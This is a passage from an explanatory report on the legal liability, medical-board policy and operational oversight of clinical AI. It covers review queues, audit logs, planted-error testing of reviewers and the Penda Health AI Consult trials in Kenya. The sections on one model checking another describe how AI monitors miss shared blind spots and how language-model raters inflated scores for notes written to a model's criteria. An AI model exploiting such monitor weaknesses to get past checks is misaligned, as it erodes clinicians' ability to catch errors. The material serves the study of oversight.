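A law shielding doctors from liability could also leave an injured patient with nobody to claim from if a contract like the one in Alabama protected the developer. The AMA's proposals on insurance and developers' liability would reduce this risk, but only if legislators passed them together with the shield. Insurance pays nothing unless a court can hold the insured company liable.

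The AMA has changed its position somewhat. Its earlier principles, quoted by Medical Economics, also sought to limit doctors' liability for using AI, but said this liability should adhere "to current legal approaches to medical liability". The AMA now wants claims over faulty AI to be brought against manufacturers and vendors, and possibly health systems, rather than against doctors as malpractice claims. This would protect its members, but the argument about control could still be right.

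Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, Bettelheim reports. They say flaws are hard for a hospital to identify because the systems are opaque. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating these devices and opposes extra monitoring that doesn't reflect a product's actual risk.

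### What medical boards expect of doctors

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them, but they don't award compensation to patients. In April 2024, their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, issued *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy that holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm that occurs.

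Read literally, this is stricter than negligence law, which holds doctors liable only for harm caused by substandard care. The policy softens it with the provision that a board's scrutiny should depend on the tool's function and risk. An AI whose tasks come close to practising medicine would attract more scrutiny than one that schedules appointments.

The policy also affects doctors who only consult a model. A doctor who follows the model's recommendation should be able to explain why, and may fall below the standard of care if she can't, even if the patient does well. She can't ignore a recommendation once the model has produced it. If she departs from it, she should document why, and the reason should generally be that following it would not have met the standard of care.

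The FSMB doesn't want to ban "black box" tools, whose workings nobody can follow, but it expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. This requirement helps prevent thoughtless approval, but it can't reveal an error in the underlying data. With the misread kidney result, a doctor could easily meet the requirement and still harm the patient, because her rationale would start from the wrong number.

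The policy also makes doctors responsible for explaining care to patients. Doctors should tell patients when and how they use AI, and get consent before using it in a patient's care. They must also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, since an AI-generated list of risks and benefits doesn't amount to informed consent.

The policy gives organisations a smaller role. As JD Supra summarises it, hospitals and insurers that choose decision-support tools should educate doctors about them, give doctors access to performance reports and regularly review whether the tools work. These duties are sensible, but a state medical board mainly has authority over the people it licenses, so it could discipline the doctor who approved the wrong dose much more easily than the hospital that never showed her the photograph.

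Early reviews of the policy were mixed, according to Law360. Humayun Chaudhry, the FSMB's president, defended it as some of the first guidance to set out clearly how doctors can meet their professional duties when using AI.

### AI that works with little supervision

The 2024 policy assumes a doctor is using the tool, which leaves a gap when the AI works alone. If an AI renews a prescription and no doctor sees it, a board may have no licensee to discipline.

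In 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a workgroup on this problem. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* says the group will pay particular attention to tools that perform clinical functions with limited or no direct physician supervision. The group's topics include services sold directly to consumers, state pilots that waive existing rules, and what standard of care should apply to an AI tool.

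Consumer advocates also pressed the boards to act. In July, Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) asked whether AI that companies market as clinical support is moving into the unauthorised practice of medicine, and warned that even limited pilots can quickly turn into autonomous decision-making with less involvement from doctors. Laws against unauthorised practice give states one way to act against a company that has no licensed doctor. Since January 2026, California's licensing boards have also been able to act against developers whose AI falsely implies that a licensed professional is giving the advice.

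The FSMB's recommendations followed in December. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that the federation wants physician-level standards for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. The recommendations are not binding and will affect companies only where state boards adopt them.

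A physician-level standard would let patients judge an AI's conduct against a competent doctor's. If a competent doctor would have asked for a recent kidney test before renewing metformin, an AI that didn't ask would fall short. The standard fits less well for errors that doctors hardly ever make, such as describing a test result that the patient never uploaded. It could also be too low in areas where AI already outperforms doctors. A model that missed a diagnosis might meet the standard because most generalists would have missed it too, even if competing models would have found it.

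### Whether to license AI systems

Some proposals would go beyond standards and license the AI itself. State of Utah slides from 2026 list a "licensure model" among the national ideas under discussion, with a defined scope of practice, a competency check and supervised deployment. According to the slides, existing rules have no category for systems that behave like supervised or partly autonomous practitioners, and liability for them remains unsettled. The bill in Congress that would let FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs comes close to licensing, since the state would also have to allow it.

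Licensing would put a named system under a medical board's authority, limit what it may do and give patients a place to complain. An AI licensed to renew metformin would not be allowed to start prescribing insulin just because an update had made it able to. Device clearance already does some of this, but the FDA judges a product before sale and monitors it afterwards, whereas a medical board is used to investigating the care of a particular patient.

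Licensing a model would differ from licensing a doctor in several ways. Licensing exams test knowledge in people who have also spent years with patients under supervision, so the same score means less for a model. Each new version of the model would also need a new exam. Suspending a model could cut off thousands of people at once, rather than one doctor's patients, so a board might be reluctant to do it. The threat of losing a licence would have to deter the company, since a model has no career to protect. A licence also doesn't compensate anyone who is harmed, so a licensing law would need to specify which company pays and require it to carry insurance.

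The AMA's opposition hardened during 2026. Tyroch's resolution, which doctors in private practice considered before the June meeting, was also meant to stop the FSMB from opening the way to licences for AI "providers". At that meeting, delegates debated whether the association should study the regulation and licensure of autonomous clinical AI, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Under the June policy, such tools should also be subject to appropriate rules on liability and documentation, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. By November, the AMA had adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

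The AMA treats AI as a tool that supports health care and reserves the practice of medicine for physicians. This position is clear about titles and licences, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for an AI that already renews prescriptions or advises people at home. Refusing such a system a licence protects patients only if the state also stops it from doing the work or holds the company behind it responsible for the results. Otherwise, the 68-year-old could get the same wrong advice from a system that no medical board supervises.

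## How oversight is built into a deployed system

A clinic that uses a model with patients has to make its own arrangements for catching errors, whatever legislators decide about licences. Having a clinician approve the advice is only one of them. Some errors are easiest to stop before the model writes anything, and others become apparent weeks after the patient has read the advice.

### One message through a clinic

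Suppose the 68-year-old's clinic runs a message service in which a multimodal model drafts replies and a clinician approves them. She sends the printout showing an eGFR of 38 and the photograph of her foot, and asks whether to change her metformin dose. A well-designed service would have a control at each of nine points:

1. The clinic lists the permitted uses in advance. Questions about a drug the patient already takes are on the list. Requests to start insulin are not, so they go straight to a doctor.
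2. Software checks the data. It confirms that both pictures arrived, that the name on the printout matches her account and that the blood sample is recent. It also asks her to confirm the 38.
3. A fixed rule withholds some advice. Because the clinic has only one eGFR and it is below 45, the model may propose a repeat test but may not recommend a dose.
4. Urgent cases skip the queue. Any photograph of skin from a patient with diabetes goes to a nurse, who telephones her about the foot without waiting for a draft.
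5. The software assigns the draft to a clinician who is on duty, may prescribe metformin and has not reached the day's limit on reviews.
6. The reviewing clinician opens the printout, then approves, edits or rejects the draft. Rejecting it takes no more clicks than approving it.
7. The patient receives the approved text, with the clinician's name, a date for the blood test and the symptoms that should make her call sooner.
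8. A nurse gets a reminder if the patient misses the test or nobody has examined her foot.
9. A log records all of this.

In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic recommend similar checks for missing data and inconsistencies in each case, and a clinician's explicit approval for high-impact decisions.

The rule about photographs is deliberately crude. If the system alerted the nurse only when the model detected a wound, any wound the model missed would wait in the queue with everything else.

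If the software simplifies the message or translates it into Spanish after the clinician has approved it, the patient reads advice that no clinician has checked.

### When the hours are not there

A reviewer needs perhaps six minutes to read the patient's message, open the pictures, look something up and correct a draft. At that rate, reviewing 200 plans a day takes 20 clinician-hours. If one clinician can review carefully for five hours a day, the clinic needs four clinicians every day, plus cover for holidays and illness.

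With only two reviewers, the clinic has ten hours of review time a day. The reviewers can spend three minutes on each of the day's 200 plans, or six minutes on 100 of them and leave the rest for the next day. If they leave 100 every day, the backlog reaches 500 after five days, and a new routine message waits about a week for an answer.

Managers notice a backlog because patients complain about it. Three-minute reviews look like good service because everyone gets a reply the same day, so a clinic under pressure will probably gradually adopt them. A hurried reviewer can still check the dose in the draft, but she will probably miss more of what the draft leaves out.

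The clinic can decide in advance what to cut back when reviewers don't have enough time. It could permit fewer uses, or set the software to stop accepting routine questions once the day's review hours are full and give patients a telephone number instead. Patients won't like this, but they will know that nobody has answered them yet.

### A model that checks clinicians in Kenya

Another way to save reviewers' time is to have the model check the clinician's decisions, instead of the reverse. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, provide most of Kenya's primary care.

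Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of the medical record. Whenever the clinician finished a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model read the record so far and returned one of three signals:

- green, a tick that meant no concerns;
- yellow, a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician could open or ignore;
- red, a pop-up for safety-critical problems, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

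The clinician could keep the original decision even after a red alert. At first, Penda ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently, so Penda could see what it would have flagged. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study concerned an AI tool, rated the records of 5,666 of those visits.

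| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, first month | Reduction with the tool, main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The main-period figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most treatment errors remained.

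The tool's effect seems to have depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. In the first month, clinicians had training but little encouragement. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, which suggests that clinicians with the tool often missed the alerts or did not act on them. Penda made the software faster and more reliable, then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers at resolving red alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The study can't separate the effect of the better software from that of the coaching, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

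Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians may have learned better habits, or just what in a note triggers an alert.

The checking took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. About six in ten patients did not answer the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

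To test whether the tool benefited patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed results for 9,347 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

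The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, and the researchers linked no serious harm to it. They added no incentives to use it, so the trial is a better guide to what a clinic would get without a determined rollout.

Individual patients can benefit a lot even if the average benefit is small. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed an infant's heart defect. She credited the tool with helping her catch it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

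### One model checking another

A clinic can also have a second model check the first model's draft before the clinician reviews it, much as g-AMIE's screening agent checked replies during interviews. Running GPT-4o in the Kenyan trial cost only about four US cents per patient.

The benefit of having a second model check the first depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose the first model's plans are seriously wrong in 3% of cases, and the second model caught 80% of the errors in a test. If real errors resemble the test errors, 0.6% of plans will still be seriously wrong after the check. But if half of the real errors come from blind spots that both models share, the second model will miss all of those and a fifth of the rest, leaving 1.8% of plans seriously wrong.

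A checking model can miss many errors. In the Kenyan data, physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where AI Consult's last signal on treatment was red and 34% of those where it was green. Green visits were therefore safer, but a green signal was poor evidence that the treatment was right. In one case that staff reported as a safety problem, the tool failed to suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

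Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. By their ratings, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% by the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest the gap may have arisen because clinicians had been writing notes to meet one language model's criteria, and other language models then rated those notes. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' more often than the physicians' agreed with one another, but this doesn't rule out biases shared between the models.

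For these reasons, it is safer to use a second model to add scrutiny than to remove it. The second model could hold a draft or send it to a more senior reviewer. Before letting drafts skip review because the second model had passed them, a clinic would need to know how many of the real errors found by people that model also detects. Using models from different companies should help, as it did in the NOHARM tests, but they may still miss the same errors because companies train their models on much of the same text.

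### What the log must hold

During the first month of the Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending that the child's breathing be reassessed and oxygen given. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements and red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen.

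A log therefore has to record what the clinician saw as well as what the model produced. In the version of the metformin case where the model misread an eGFR of 28 as 58, an investigator would need the following:

| What the log holds | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including both photographs and any records the model received | Whether the model had a legible result |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Which other patients the same fault may have affected |
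| Original draft, with the values the model extracted | Whether the 58 came from the model |
| What appeared on the reviewer's screen, and when | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Her edits, and the text the patient received | Whether she removed an error or added one |
| The reviewer's name and role, and the time she spent | Whether she was qualified, and how rushed she was |
| Outcome, such as later tests and hospital admissions | Whether the patient came to harm |

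The system needs to save the model's draft itself, because a language model can give a different answer when rerun on the same inputs. The record also needs to identify the exact model version. Agweyu and colleagues report the release of GPT-4o they used, its settings and the full text of its instructions, and a clinic could record the same details automatically.

Review time is easy to misread, because a draft left open over lunch appears to have had a 40-minute review. A record of which documents the reviewer opened is more informative, though reviewers who know this is recorded may click on every document out of caution.

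Patient outcomes are the hardest data to collect. A patient may go to a different hospital three weeks later, and the clinic will find out only if somebody asks. Lawsuits can be filed years later, so it makes sense to keep the log for as long as the medical record, not just for the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act.

### Whether the review works

Managers can easily count how many drafts reviewers approve, but the approval rate proves nothing by itself. Here are three reviewers who each receive 1,000 plans, of which 30 are seriously wrong:

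| What the reviewer does | Plans approved | Seriously wrong plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects all 30 wrong plans and no others | 970 | 0 |
| Rejects 18 wrong plans and 12 sound ones | 970 | 12 |
| Rejects 30 plans at random | 970 | About 29 |

All three have an approval rate of 97%. To tell them apart, the clinic has to know which plans were wrong.

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to test screeners. Each day, a clinic could add two drafts containing errors to the reviewers' queue, written for invented patients, and make sure the software can't send them to anyone. Reviewers would know that the clinic plants errors but not which drafts contain them. After 25 working days the clinic would have 50 results. If reviewers caught 30,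 their estimated detection rate would be 60%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

The planted errors should include omitted recommendations as well as wrong ones, since most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert. If so, patients benefit, but the measured rate holds only while the planting continues.

In a blind second review, another clinician assesses a sample of the same cases without seeing the first one's decision. For some cases the clinic should also hide the model's draft, because it may lead both clinicians to make the same mistake. The sample has to include approved plans, because those contain the errors the first clinician missed. When two physicians in the Penda study rated the treatment in the same visit on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of each other only 67% of the time. A single disagreement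 is therefore weak evidence about the first reviewer, but the clinic should look more closely at a reviewer who disagrees with colleagues much more often than others do.

The choice of second reviewer also matters. Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful recommendations in the 100 audited cases would have been well under one in 1,000. The two teams probably used different standards, though the tool or the cases may also have changed.

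Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the clinicians' final notes. The tool fully removed a risk from the clinicians' own notes in 118 cases, so its benefits and harms were closer than they appeared in the audit.

Override and edit rates have the same weakness as the approval rate unless someone judges whether the changes were right. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284. A manager who saw only the overrides might have wrongly concluded that the tool was bad or that the clinicians were right to act independently.

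Edit counts can mislead in a similar way, because a reviewer who softens the tone of every message makes more edits than one who corrects a single fatal dose. Counting changes to the medical content separately would help.

Outcomes are the best check on all these measures, if the clinic chooses the right ones. In the Penda study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that measured success by how few patients went elsewhere would therefore have rewarded bad prescribing. For metformin, repeat kidney tests and hospital admissions would be better outcomes to track.

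### Updates, incidents and the off switch

All these measurements describe one version of the model. To check a new version, a clinic can keep a fixed set of past cases with agreed answers, run both versions on them, and have clinicians read the cases where the advice has changed. The set should include cases that earlier versions got wrong. The new version can then run silently on live messages for a few weeks, as AI Consult did for Penda's comparison group, before any patient sees its advice.

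Sometimes the clinic doesn't know that the model has changed. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups, issued guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to set up clear channels with vendors so that they hear about updates that call for an extra check. Running a few dozen test cases every night would also reveal some unannounced changes.

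The clinic's own adjustments also need testing. Penda found that setting the alert threshold too low produced so many alerts that clinicians might start to ignore them. After a large update, the clinic should repeat the planted-error test, because reviewers have learned to look for the old version's mistakes.

Some errors will still reach patients. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to treat these as patient safety events, record them internally and report them confidentially to an independent organisation. An organisation that receives 40 reports of misread kidney results can identify the model as the cause, even if each clinic saw only one and may have blamed a bad photograph. But this reporting is voluntary, and reports cover only a small share of errors. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the ten-week study, while the physicians' ratings imply many thousands of treatment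 errors in the same visits. Incident reports help explain how harm happens, as the infant's death shows, but they can't measure how often the advice is wrong.

Somebody must be able to stop the system when a fault is serious. Kenya's medical-device regulator had decided that the tool in the later Kenyan trial was outside its remit, but the trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. An ordinary clinic has no such board, so it needs to name a person on each shift who can switch off the model without calling a meeting, and to agree in advance on what would justify this. One confirmed case of a dangerous dose reaching a patient might be enough to suspend advice on doses while the rest of the service continues. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) makes it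 part of a physician's job to intervene when technology fails a patient, so the clinic must give physicians the means to do so.

Switching off the model doesn't help patients who have already received its advice. The clinic would have to search the log for everyone who received advice from the faulty version, and contact them. The clinic would also still receive 200 questions a day. If it no longer has the staff to answer them without the model, a manager may hesitate to switch the model off even when there is good reason to. A trial shutdown on a quiet afternoon would show whether the clinic can cope.

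### Guidance for American hospitals

The Joint Commission and CHAI also ask hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, find out how vendors tested their tools, check that the tools work for local patients and train the staff who use them. They recommend monitoring a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about care. This advice is sensible but general. It doesn't include testing reviewers with planted errors, a minimum review time or a procedure for switching a tool off, so a hospital could follow all of it without learning whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

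CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks in May, covering eight areas such as assessing risk and managing outside suppliers. According to the newsletter p4sc4l, the playbooks call for named people to receive reports of problems, defined triggers for reporting them, and the authority to suspend a tool. This would fill one of the gaps.

Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certificate the following week. The certificate covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring, training and efforts to reduce risk and bias, but does not validate any AI product. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey announced that it was the first health system to earn one. Its patients can infer that the organisation has procedures for overseeing AI, but not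 that a particular tool gives good advice about a drug such as metformin.

Monitoring also costs money, and the contract may determine who pays. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) warns that developers' licence agreements may leave the buyer to monitor the tool after launch and train the clinicians who use it. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to settle these responsibilities before they buy. A large hospital can negotiate the terms and employ people to run the tests, but a small clinic that struggles to find 20 hours a day for review probably can't do either. It would need to share the work with its vendor or a group of clinics.
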